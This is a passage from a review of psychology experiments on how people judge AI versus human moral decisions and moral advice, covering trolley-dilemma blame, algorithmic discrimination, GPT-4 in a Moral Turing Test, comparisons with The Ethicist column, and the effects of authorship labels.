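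The third experiment counts against the idea that "moral" and "blame" lead people to judge the agent, while "permissible" and "wrong" lead them to judge the act. In it, 236 new students read both the trolley and the footbridge case, and their permissibility ratings differed in the trolley case (50.0 for the AI and 58.6 for the human). The overall difference between AI and human on morality and blame was no longer significant. If we average the published trolley ratings, the AI's behaviour was about 5 points less moral and 3.5 points more blameworthy, compared with 8.6 and 12.3 in the first experiment. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as consistent with each other. Both experiments found some harshness toward the AI, but on different measures, which suggests the effect is near the limit of what samples of this size can detect.

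There was no such harshness in the footbridge case. In the second experiment, 194 students rated pushing the man as far less moral than letting five people die (37.5 against 63.8), whether a person or a machine had done it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the horror of the push takes up people's attention, while the less emotional trolley case leaves them free to think about whether a machine should be deciding. They did not test this explanation.

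Their published averages also partly match the coal-mine studies. Students blamed the AI about 10 points more than the human for letting the five die in the trolley case, both in the first experiment (41.6 against 31.9) and in the third (44.4 against 34.0). For diverting the trolley, they blamed the AI 15 points more in the first experiment but 3 points less in the third. The difference in blame was therefore more consistent for inaction than for diverting the trolley, although the interaction between the agent and the choice was not statistically significant in either experiment.

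### Reasons that observers supply

One explanation for the extra blame is that people can easily imagine why a human would hold back from sending a train into a stranger. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that observers simulate the human's decision and find a justification for it, but have trouble doing the same for a robot.

Malle's work on drone strikes fits this idea. As *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises it, participants read about a decision to launch a strike on a terrorist, which would endanger a child, or to cancel it and risk an attack. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. In the mine, by contrast, people blamed humans less for not acting. The difference may be because people assume that a pilot who launches is following orders. In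 both cases, they blamed the human less for the choice that had an obvious excuse. However, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues call their support for this explanation mixed in the 2025 paper.

If observers supply reasons for a human and not for a robot, the robot might be judged more favorably if it states its own. Malle and Elizabeth Phillips tested this in *A Robot's Justifications, but Not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust* (2023), and the title summarizes the result. An explanation tells people what led to the act, while a justification gives a reason the act was acceptable, so only a justification is moral reasoning in the sense used here. For example, a care robot that withholds a painkiller could explain that its schedule showed no dose due, or justify the decision by saying that another dose would have endangered the patient.

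This finding suggests that people respond to the content of a machine's moral reasons and do not dismiss them because a machine gave them. But it concerns only robots that give different kinds of reasons, so it does not show whether the same justification would excuse a human more or less.

### Intentions and outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), a book by César Hidalgo, Diana Orghian and colleagues, is the broadest attempt at a general rule. They wrote dozens of scenarios, about subjects from car accidents to biased hiring, and randomly assigned participants to read either a human or a machine version of each. Their best-known conclusion is that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by their outcomes. In one scenario, a politician or an algorithm could save half a town from a tsunami for certain, but gambles on evacuating the whole town. When the gamble failed,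 participants judged the algorithm more harshly. They seem to have given the politician credit for trying to save everyone.

Other experiments give little support to the claim about outcomes. If it held for permissibility, success should have raised the machines' ratings more than the humans' in the stories by Bigman and Gray. Jason's recovery raised HealthComp's rating by 0.80 and Dr. Jones's by 0.62, but those figures come from separate experiments with slightly different wording. In the missile experiment, which randomly assigned both the decider and the outcome, the effect of success did not differ significantly between human and machine.

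The trolley results do not fit the idea that people judge an AI by how many people survive. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students rated the AI's behaviour about equally moral whether it diverted the trolley to save five people (52.5) or did not (53.7). In the footbridge case, they gave an AI that pushed the man 39.1 and an AI that let five people die 64.1. The pattern Hidalgo and colleagues found could still hold, because they used participants' own ratings of harm and intention rather than the number of deaths, but it does not mean that people apply a simple utilitarian standard to machines.

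### Weaker outrage at algorithms that discriminate

The claim about intentions has better support, mostly from research on discrimination. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues compared reactions to hiring decisions that disadvantaged women. People were less outraged when an algorithm made the decisions, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. They saw the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice, which accounted for the difference in outrage.

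Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, review evidence that people react less strongly to an AI's misconduct or mistakes than to a human's. People report less anger when an AI betrays them in a trust game and less dissatisfaction when a robot pharmacist makes a prescription error. They are also less willing to sign a petition against a discriminatory system if it is an algorithm. In the researchers' own work, weaker reactions to an AI's unethical decisions were associated with lower perceived agency and experience.

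People may judge a discriminating AI more leniently because they think it has no motive to discriminate, as in the hiring studies. Another proposed explanation is free will. Hu and colleagues cite work in which people wanted less punishment for a discriminating AI because they thought it could not have chosen otherwise. Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli (2021) propose a third explanation, that people are less likely to see bias when an algorithm's decisions favour men or white applicants because they believe it applies the same rules to everyone. The first two explanations can be defended as reasonable leniency, since motive and choice also matter when people blame each other. The third involves a factual mistake, because an algorithm can apply the same rules to everyone and still discriminate.

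Low perceived mind therefore appears in explanations of both harshness and leniency. A machine that cannot feel or choose seems unfit to decide about surgery, and for the same reason it seems a poor target for anger when it discriminates. These judgments are consistent because permission to decide is different from guilt for a bad decision, and we treat small children the same way. This reasoning also predicts that people will blame an AI more as it seems more like a person. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study of real transgressions, such as racist automatic tagging of photos, in which participants who perceived a more human-like mind in the AI tended to blame it more. Mind perception explains the coal mine case less well, since people there blame a robot more than a human for not acting.

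### A manager's verdict on somebody else

In all these cases the machine does something to people, but a machine can also pass moral judgment on what someone else did. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025), in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, asked people about an employee who refuses to help a colleague with a reputation for being uncooperative. They chose this case because people tend to rate the refusal as neither good nor bad, so they are less likely to be pleased or annoyed by whether an evaluator agrees with them.

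In the first experiment, each participant saw one manager's verdict, from either a human or an AI, that the refusal was good or bad. Participants were slightly less willing to accept a negative verdict than a positive one, and whether the manager was human or AI made no significant difference. In the second experiment, participants saw the verdicts of a human and an AI manager who disagreed. They preferred the AI's verdict when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, but had no clear preference when the positions were reversed.

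In *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, an account of the study for Springer Nature's research blog, the researchers tentatively attribute the result to perceived motives. A human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI that approves may seem to be applying a rule. They did not measure what motives participants inferred. The explanation also implies that people should prefer an approving AI to a condemning one, but participants showed no clear preference when both managers were AIs. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily, because it is one positive result among several comparisons.

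## Rating moral reasoning without knowing who wrote it

In most experiments on moral decisions, participants know whether a human or a machine acted, and few of them read any reasons. Other researchers have given people moral reasoning to read without telling them who wrote it. If readers in such a blind test rate an AI's reasoning as highly as a person's, then something other than the text puts people off AI moral advice.

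### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of intelligence that a computer passes if human judges question it and cannot tell its answers from a person's. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, a version in which the conversation is about morality. They suggested that a machine that passed would count as morally intelligent on some definitions.

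A machine could fail the test by giving better answers than the human. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague who steals from the till. The human gives a careless one-line reply, and the machine weighs loyalty against honesty in detail. A judge who has learned to expect this difference would identify the machine every time. Allen and colleagues therefore proposed a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are more moral instead of guessing who wrote them. The machine passes if the judges consider its answers at least as moral as the human's. The result depends heavily on which human the machine is compared with.

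Neither test shows whether the machine understands what it writes. Aharoni and colleagues, who ran modified forms of both on GPT-4, point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

### GPT-4 against the best student answers

Aharoni and colleagues simplified the format by having participants read finished passages instead of questioning anyone. They chose the 286 participants to match US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers did not ask GPT-4 to pass for a human, because most people who use an LLM don't ask it to.

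The passages concerned five moral wrongs, such as shooting a dog or hitting a pizza delivery boy, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, 68 students in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why it was or was not wrong. Two raters then picked the best student answer, considering its quality, whether it gave a moral reason and how much they agreed with it. GPT-4 answered the same question with a 600-character limit, and the researchers kept its first response. This favoured the humans, since the best of dozens of student answers was compared with GPT-4's only attempt. The researchers also corrected grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases like "in my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's answers.

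In the pair about the robbery for drug money, the student wrote that "he robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 described the threat as "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy".

Participants saw the two passages side by side and answered ten questions about them, such as which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous. The researchers scored each choice of the AI's passage as −1, each choice of the student's as +1 and each answer of "no preference" as 0. For each question, a person's total over the ten pairs could range from −10, if they always chose the AI's passage, to +10, if they always chose the student's.

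| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 |
| More rational | −2.40 |
| Agree with more | −2.10 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 |
| More fair | −1.12 |
| Better person | −1.08 |

There was no reliable difference on the other three questions, which were about compassion, emotion and bias. The median score across all ten questions was −1.40, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test.

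The typical preference was modest. Someone who chose the AI's passage in four pairs and the student's in three, with no preference in the rest, would score −1 on that question. Aharoni and colleagues nevertheless report a large effect, r = −0.64. They appear to have calculated it by dividing the test statistic, −10.88, by the square root of the number of participants (about 16.9). An r calculated this way is large when most people lean the same way, even if each leans only a little.

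The preference for GPT-4 was stronger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention. On a scale from −5 to +5, where negative scores favored GPT-4, the median was −0.90 for moral wrongs and −0.40 for breaches of convention.

Participants also seem to have had people in mind while they answered. When the researchers asked who had written the passages, 153 of the 286 said university undergraduates, and only seven guessed that an AI was involved. Nearly everyone was therefore rating the trustworthiness of an imagined person. Aharoni and colleagues warn that people who regard AIs as virtuous and trustworthy might accept bad advice from them. The ratings support that warning for unlabeled AI text, but they don't show that anyone would trust a writer they knew to be an AI.

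### Picking out the computer

Next, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven of the ten pairs, and 80.1% were right more than half the time. GPT-4's passages therefore failed the Moral Turing Test, although they had passed the comparative version. Accuracy was highest for a case about trying on a shirt in a store (82.2%) and lowest for one about setting a fire (58.0%), where participants did not do reliably better than guessing.

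Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages by the quality of their reasoning. The study's results offer only mixed support for this. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for moral wrongs, but participants were slightly better at identifying its passages on convention (73% against 70%). Asked how the human and computer passages had differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice, 70% mentioned length, and 48% mentioned how rational the explanation was. Participants gave these answers after learning that a chatbot was involved, and they may not know which cues they used. Still, the answers suggest that they relied more on wording and length than on the reasoning.

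At the end of the survey, the same people rated how willing they were to consider asking an AI for moral advice. The average was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint of 3. They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could surpass a human in moral intelligence (2.62) and favoured regulating the moral information that chatbots share (3.44).

The survey shows that people can rate an AI's moral reasoning highly when they don't know its source and still be reluctant to consult an AI. These responses can be consistent, because the researchers had not told participants whose passages they had preferred, and someone can prefer GPT-4's paragraph to a student's and still want to take a real problem to a friend or a priest. Garcia and colleagues report a related finding: their participants agreed more with justifications they believed were human, whoever had actually written them.

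### How much of the advantage is style

*Scientific Reports*, which published the article by Aharoni and colleagues, also published a reply to it. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes the high ratings to the way LLMs write. If that is right, participants rated GPT-4 highly because it sounded like a good moral reasoner, and the ratings are weak evidence that its reasons were better.

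The robbery passages show why this is hard to settle. "A violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" sounds more educated than "he hurt an innocent man", but the two phrases make much the same point. An editor could rewrite the student's answer in GPT-4's vocabulary without adding any reasons. But GPT-4 also gave a reason that rewording the student's answer would not supply. It argued that the stolen money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm, while the student mentioned addiction only as the robber's motive.

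Aharoni and colleagues acknowledged the problem. GPT-4's passages were longer, and the researchers chose not to shorten them further because they wanted to test GPT-4 as people ordinarily encounter it. They also note that style and content may not be fully separable, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. For future studies, they propose matching length more closely or having humans and AI express their moral responses as illustrations instead of words.

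One of their results is hard to explain by style alone. Readers preferred GPT-4's reasoning more strongly on moral wrongs such as armed robbery than on cases such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, though it presumably wrote about both in much the same register. Either its reasons were better on the moral wrongs, or formal language impresses readers more when the subject is serious. To find out, an experimenter would have to collect reasons from both students and an LLM, then write up each list in both styles. If the ratings followed the style whichever list it was applied to, the stylistic explanation would be right.

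### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

Undergraduates writing a few sentences for a course are an undemanding comparison for AI. Several teams have instead compared it with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM output first with that of a representative sample of Americans and then with columns by the ethicist Appiah. Readers who did not know the source rated the LLM's advice above both on qualities that included trustworthiness and correctness.

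Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, raise two concerns about this comparison. GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with some of the columns, which may have given it an unfair advantage on those dilemmas. The raters were also laypeople, who might miss subtle flaws that a specialist would catch. The second concern also applies to a 2023 study by Piers Howe and colleagues, in which people could not tell ChatGPT's advice from that of professional columnists and liked it better.

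The Wharton School team had tried to avoid both problems in an experiment first reported by Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* They took 20 dilemmas that the column published between May and August 2023 and gave them to a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021. To match the style, they included one of Appiah's replies in their instructions as a model and kept adjusting the instructions until the answers had the right format. GPT-4's advice averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

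In one dilemma, a man has hidden from his spouse of ten years that a trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. GPT-4's response expressed sympathy for the wish to be loved for oneself rather than one's money. But it argued that the secret had kept the spouse, a doctor who works long hours, from making informed choices about how hard to work. It encouraged him to tell the truth.

The raters were 100 people from an online platform, a group of Wharton MBA students, and an expert panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Some rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

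| Raters | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Only the online participants' preference for GPT-4 was statistically significant. GPT-4 and Appiah had nearly the same average scores. In the later analysis, Meincke and colleagues estimated that the true difference lies between 0.26 points in Appiah's favour and 0.48 in GPT-4's, so a large advantage for Appiah on this scale is unlikely.

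The expert evidence is much weaker than the table suggests, because only 11 experts made the 110 choices. The confidence interval that Meincke and colleagues report for this group corresponds to experts choosing GPT-4's advice between about 34% and 75% of the time. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* says the result shows that even experienced professionals could not tell which advice was more useful. It would be safer to conclude that the panel was too small to reveal anything but a strong preference.

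The experts and students may not have been fully blind either. Both groups said in comments that they suspected an AI had written some of the advice, and Terwiesch and Meincke think most of these raters had worked out the study's design by the time they finished. It isn't clear how this affected the ratings, since the same raters said they found it hard to tell which advice came from the AI.

GPT-4's lead over Appiah was smaller than its success against the students might suggest. Style could be part of the reason, because the Wharton team deliberately removed much of the difference in how the two sides wrote. But the team also compared GPT-4 with a distinguished philosopher rather than a student, and either change could have narrowed the gap.

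### What readers reward

These raters had no answer key. They reported which advice seemed more useful or more moral, and advice can seem so for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. According to Penn Today, when Terwiesch sent Appiah the results, Appiah attributed them to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. Terwiesch agreed. Advice close to what most people already think should do well with readers, whether or not it is right.

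Averaging the ratings adds to this advantage. Suppose half the readers give a piece of advice 7 because it changes how they see their problem, and the other half give it 1. Its average is 4, below that of inoffensive advice that everyone rates 5. Terwiesch and Meincke point out that someone with a real dilemma might be better off with the controversial advice, because they can easily ignore it if it doesn't help. They also suspect that GPT-4's training on human feedback taught it to avoid controversy and be agreeable, which would help it in this kind of contest.

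Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that LLMs are "way better" at reasoning about morality than a typical person is. He may be right, but blind ratings alone can't establish this because they measure how good the reasoning seems to readers, who won't mark an argument down for a flaw they miss.

### Before and after people see the advice

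Blind ratings cannot show how a label affects people's judgments, because the raters don't see one. Meincke and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment with the same 20 dilemmas. They randomly assigned 642 laypeople to three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. Another group read both pieces of advice, labeled with their true sources, and chose the more useful one. The third group made the same choice without the labels.

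People who had seen no advice chose the AI for 27.4% of dilemmas, compared with 46.8% among people who read the advice with its sources and 53.7% among people who read it without them.

Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% as a fall in algorithm aversion once people see how good the advice is. This is plausible, but the groups answered different questions, which the researchers concede may explain some of the rise. Someone could want advice from a human expert and still think a particular answer from ChatGPT is the more useful of two. Each stage also involved different people, so the rise does not reflect individuals changing their minds.

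If reading the advice did make people more open to the AI, it may be partly because they had expected something colder. Myers and Everett found that people expect AI advisors to be more utilitarian and trust them less for it. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett explains this result in terms of whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses. In its reply about the trust fund, GPT-4 wrote about honesty and love, which does not fit the expectation of a more utilitarian advisor.

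In four of the 20 dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. These included whether to move beach gear that someone has left to reserve a spot, and whether to pay admission to a historical site owned by the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these cases were less emotional than the others, and that Appiah gave clear instructions where GPT-4 was more abstract. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is tentative. Still, it suggests that people were responding to the content of the advice, not just getting used to the idea of an AI advisor.

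The comparison between the two groups that read the advice is cleaner, since they answered the same question about the same texts. Displaying the sources reduced the AI's share by 6.9 percentage points. By itself, this figure cannot show whether the label hurt GPT-4 or helped Appiah, because each person was choosing between the two. But participants also rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7, and the regression that Meincke and colleagues fitted to those ratings implies these averages:

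| Advice from | Sources hidden | Sources shown |
|---|---|---|
| Appiah | 4.94 | 5.18 |
| GPT-4 | 5.05 | 4.90 |

Showing the sources raised Appiah's score by 0.24 points and lowered GPT-4's by 0.15, though the drop was not statistically significant. Most of the change therefore came from higher ratings for Appiah, which resembles the human favoritism that Zhang and Gosline found with advertisements. Raters may equally have been favoring expertise, since Appiah is a professional ethicist. The analysis of these ratings was exploratory, and people who see two answers side by side may lower one score just to contrast it with the other.

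Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people read an AI's recommendation alongside a human expert's before learning which is which. They recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. Someone who refuses moral advice from machines on principle has a reason to want to know the source first, however good the advice is.

### Newer models and more suspicious readers

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced both. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues studied a wider range of models to examine whether LLMs reason morally or only sound as if they do. They classified more than 600 responses from 13 LLMs to six classic moral dilemmas, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following abstract principles. They had other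 language models do the scoring, so their work does not show how human readers would rate the same answers.

A more capable model would not necessarily get higher blind ratings. If readers mainly reward fluent and agreeable prose, which GPT-4 already wrote, better reasoning might make little difference to their ratings. Ratings could still rise in the comparison with Appiah, where advice from each source averaged only about 5 out of 7.

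It has probably also become harder to keep readers blind to authorship. Participants in the test by Aharoni and colleagues had little recent experience with chatbots, and only 2.5% suspected that an AI had written anything. Readers who now see AI-written text every day may recognise its style without being told the source. Anyone repeating the test could ask participants about their suspicions before mentioning AI, as Aharoni and colleagues did, but excluding those who suspected AI would leave a sample that is unusually bad at recognising AI text.

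## Believed author, stated author and real author

Aharoni and colleagues did not mention AI until participants had finished comparing the passages. Garcia and colleagues instead told participants from the start that some texts came from humans and some from AI, and asked them to guess who wrote each text and say whether they agreed with it. The researchers could then sort the same agreement ratings by the real author or by the author the participant had guessed. For the most troubling moral dilemmas, the two ways of sorting gave opposite results.

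### Guessing the author for money

The texts were answers to 60 short scenarios that the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues had used in 2004. Some were non-moral, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a trolley, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge, where the harm is more direct and upsetting. Thirty people answered yes or no to each scenario and wrote a justification. Two models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, did the same 30 times per scenario. Both models date from 2022 and are far weaker than current ones.

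One group of 77 participants judged answers by people and davinci-002, and another group of 76 judged answers by people and davinci-003. Each participant read about 45 answers, roughly half of them by AI, and earned a few pence for every correct guess about the author. The newer model, davinci-003, was easier to identify, with 71% of guesses correct compared with 64% for davinci-002.

Participants relied heavily on surface features. They tended to credit a text to a human if it was short, contained typos or used the first person. These clues were reasonable, because the models wrote longer texts, made few errors and seldom used "I". The models also tended to repeat the wording of the question. When asked whether it was appropriate to leave a man in need by the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery, davinci-003 first wrote that it was "not appropriate", then explained that "human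 life is more important than material possessions". In an analysis of individual words, "appropriate", "additionally" and "reason" were all signs of AI authorship, and participants treated them as such.

### Agreement by real author and by believed author

Garcia and colleagues report these gaps in agreement for the two groups combined, in standard deviations:

| Scenario | Sorted by real author | Sorted by believed author |
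|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Humans favoured (0.58) | Humans favoured (0.67) |
| Impersonal moral | No reliable difference (0.19) | Humans favoured (0.31) |
| Personal moral | AI favoured (0.49) | Humans favoured (0.50) |

In personal dilemmas, participants agreed more with answers AI had actually written, but less with answers they thought AI had written. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people value the models' moral justifications but tend to deny that a machine wrote them.

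The results for each model weaken this conclusion. In personal dilemmas, the preference for answers actually written by AI was significant for davinci-003 (0.67) but not for davinci-002 (0.31). The reduction in agreement with answers that participants believed were by AI was large in the davinci-002 group (0.84) and close to zero in the davinci-003 group (0.11). The two effects in the paradox therefore come mostly from different people reading different texts.

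Belief may still have had some effect in the davinci-003 group. If participants were right 71% of the time about both kinds of author, AI had written about 71% of the answers they called AI and 29% of those they called human. Since they preferred davinci-003's answers, the ones they called AI should have received more agreement on average. They didn't, so something linked to the guess seems to have offset the advantage.

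It is also unclear whether davinci-003's reasoning explains why it did well. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may want more deliberate reasoning when a dilemma is hard. But their agreement score weights the yes-or-no verdict and the justification equally, and davinci-003 rejected personal sacrifices more consistently than the human writers did. Someone who would never push the man off the footbridge would agree with more of davinci-003's verdicts even if its reasons were no better than a person's. Separate results for the verdicts and the justifications would help settle this.

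### Making the AI sound human

Garcia and colleagues also tested whether the models' style explained the results. They gave davinci-003 three real human answers to imitate and had it rewrite davinci-002's answers in simple language, with fewer than 120 characters and an occasional spelling mistake. The model added too many mistakes, so the researchers corrected some of them. The rewritten answers matched the human ones in average length and number of typos.

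A third group of 77 people judged these "humanized" answers alongside the human ones. They guessed the author correctly less than 60% of the time, though more often than chance. In personal dilemmas, they showed no preference for the answers written by AI (0.10), but they still agreed less with answers they believed were by AI (0.40).

The researchers take the first result as a sign that the wording had made the AI's moral judgments more acceptable. They may be right, but they humanized davinci-002's answers, and participants had shown no significant preference for the originals either. To test whether style affected the preference they found with davinci-003, the researchers would have had to humanize that model's answers.

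### Disagreement may come before the guess

Participants formed their own beliefs about authorship, so they may have disagreed with an argument first and then guessed that an AI wrote it. Garcia and colleagues use the phrase "anti-AI bias" for the second column of the table, which suggests instead that people disagree with an argument because they think an AI wrote it.

An invented example shows how this could produce both opposite results. Suppose a reader judges 100 human answers and 100 AI answers, and agrees with 50 of the human answers and 60 of the AI ones before thinking about who wrote them. The reader then guesses who wrote each one, partly from style and partly from a hunch that sensible answers come from people.

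| Real author | Reader's view | Guesses human | Guesses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Agrees with 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Human | Disagrees with 50 | 30 | 20 |
| AI | Agrees with 60 | 27 | 33 |
| AI | Disagrees with 40 | 10 | 30 |

The reader guesses correctly 128 times out of 200, or 64%, the same rate as the davinci-002 group. The reader agrees with 62 of the 102 answers they credit to humans (61%) and 48 of the 98 they credit to AI (49%). The ratings seem to show a bias of 12 percentage points against AI when sorted by believed author, even though the reader never marks an answer down for being by AI. The same ratings favour AI by 10 points when sorted by real author.

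Separating the answers by real author would not remove the problem. Among the AI answers alone, the reader agreed with 73% of those they credited to humans and 52% of those they credited to AI. The hunch that sensible answers come from people is a kind of prejudice, and in this example it is mistaken. But it affects whom people credit with an argument, not how they judge an argument they know is by an AI.

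The payments may have encouraged this way of guessing. Participants earned money for identifying the author but not for judging the argument well, so they had a reason to use any clue, including their own reaction to the argument.

Similarly, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that participants may have agreed with a judgment first and then unconsciously credited it to a human to avoid the discomfort of siding with a machine. The invented example requires only that the reader have a low opinion of what machines write, not that they feel this discomfort.

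The content of an answer could also have affected agreement and the guess separately, without either causing the other. Garcia and colleagues found that words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement. In the humanized texts, participants also treated words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of AI, although the models were no more utilitarian than the human writers. Myers and Everett found that people dislike cost-benefit reasoning and expect it from machines. Participants with these attitudes would reject an answer that used such reasoning and also attribute it to AI. The scenarios could also explain why these words predicted disagreement, since the words are common in answers about personal sacrifices, which people seldom endorse whoever is writing.

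### Clues about the direction

Typos offer a rough test of whether believing an answer is by AI lowers agreement. Participants thought answers without typos were more likely to be by AI, so those answers should have received less agreement if this belief matters. Garcia and colleagues found no difference in agreement by typos or by length, which counts somewhat against the idea that belief drives agreement. However, a typo changes only some guesses, so the expected difference would be small. Typos might also lower agreement by making the writer seem careless, which could cancel out that difference.

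The poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed has the same structure as the personal dilemmas. Readers who were not told who wrote the poems rated the AI poems higher (5.30 on a seven-point scale) than the human ones (4.18). Yet for each extra point they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. They rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, which makes it easier to believe that liking came first, though they could already have suspected who wrote it while rating.

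People's explanations of their guesses also suggest that some of them infer the author from the quality of the writing. In a related experiment on poems, Chen and colleagues found that when readers explained a guess by mentioning qualities such as beauty, emotion or meaning, the guess was "human" 90% of the time. Only 8.5% of explanations mentioned such qualities, so most people may decide in some other way, or they may reason this way without noticing.

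Other results in the same paper are consistent with belief affecting liking. In the online picture test, the tendency to call one's favourite picture human was stronger among people who disliked AI art most (24.8 percentage points) than among those who liked it most (16.6 points). We would expect this difference if thinking a picture is human makes it more enjoyable. But the tendency was still about two-thirds as strong among those who liked AI art most, which a dislike of machines doesn't readily explain.

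Research on political Twitter accounts has tested whether disagreement leads people to suspect a machine. *Disagree? (2021)* had 151 people decide whether each of 24 accounts belonged to a person or a bot. The researchers expected participants to suspect accounts with opposing opinions, but found this only in a subgroup of Twitter users. In *Not our kind of crowd!*, a study of American voters, partisanship distorted people's ability to identify bots. Disagreement therefore seems to influence some people's guesses, but this research doesn't show how much of the gap in the moral dilemmas disagreement explains.

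### Relationship advice with assigned labels

Randomly assigned labels avoid this problem. Festor and colleagues used them in two experiments, with texts that people and GPT-4 had written for earlier research. Each text advised a friend who might break up with a partner of three months or 20 years because of cheating or a move abroad. The people and GPT-4 had both been asked to sound human, and the researchers kept the 50 most human-sounding texts from each. This made false labels more believable, but it also means the results may not apply to AI advice with an obvious AI style.

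Each participant read five texts and rated four statements about each from 1 to 5. One statement, that they would be satisfied to receive the advice, measured overall quality. The other three were that the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state (cognitive empathy), to experience similar emotions or situations (emotional empathy), and to be motivated to engage with the friend empathetically (motivational empathy).

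Before the first experiment, Festor and colleagues predicted that the AI label would lower satisfaction, emotional empathy and motivational empathy. None of these effects was statistically significant. The real author mattered more, with GPT-4 leading in overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, but not in emotional empathy.

The researchers had set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.01. The label's effect on satisfaction had a p-value of 0.038, which many psychologists would have counted as significant.

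Because so many participants had failed to recall the label, Festor and colleagues made it harder to miss in the second experiment. They repeated it on every page, added a small icon of a person or a robot, and dropped the group with no label. The share who failed the recall check fell from 31% to 17%. The final sample had 500 people, whose average ratings were these:

| Rating | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label | GPT-4 text, human label | GPT-4 text, AI label |
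|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.67 | 3.28 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.65 | 3.37 | 4.22 | 4.13 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.44 | 3.12 | 3.39 | 3.05 |
| Motivational empathy | 4.04 | 3.83 | 4.37 | 4.19 |

The AI label now significantly lowered satisfaction and emotional empathy. The differences in cognitive empathy (p = 0.04) and motivational empathy (p = 0.012) again did not meet the strict threshold. There was no reliable sign that the label affected ratings of GPT-4's texts differently from ratings of people's texts.

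Festor and colleagues describe the evidence for a bias against AI as limited, and say that most of their ratings were unaffected. It seems more likely that the AI label lowered all the ratings slightly. In both experiments, all four ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label, whether a human or GPT-4 wrote the text. These comparisons are not independent, because the same people gave all four ratings, but random noise would not usually be so consistent.

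Even with the penalty, participants were more satisfied with GPT-4's advice labelled as AI (3.95) than with human advice labelled as human (3.67). People who learn the true source of both would therefore tend to prefer the AI's advice, at least when the texts are as carefully chosen as these.

The lower rating for emotional empathy is hard to call a bias, because participants were judging whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions, which should depend on whether the author is a person. It is more surprising that the label changed the answers so little. Participants who believed that an AI had written the advice rated its emotional empathy 3.08 on average, just above the middle of the scale.

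Other experiments have found clearer penalties for AI, possibly because the advice was about the participant's own life, which gave them more reason to care who was listening than participants who rated advice to a hypothetical friend. Festor and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rubin and colleagues in which people shared their own emotional experience and received a reply. People found the reply less empathic when they thought it came from an AI, and they were willing to wait much longer for one from a human.

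None of these experiments assessed whether the author's moral reasons were sound. A friend deciding whether to forgive a cheating partner faces a moral problem, but people can be satisfied with the advice because it is kind.

### A bonus for humans or a penalty on AI

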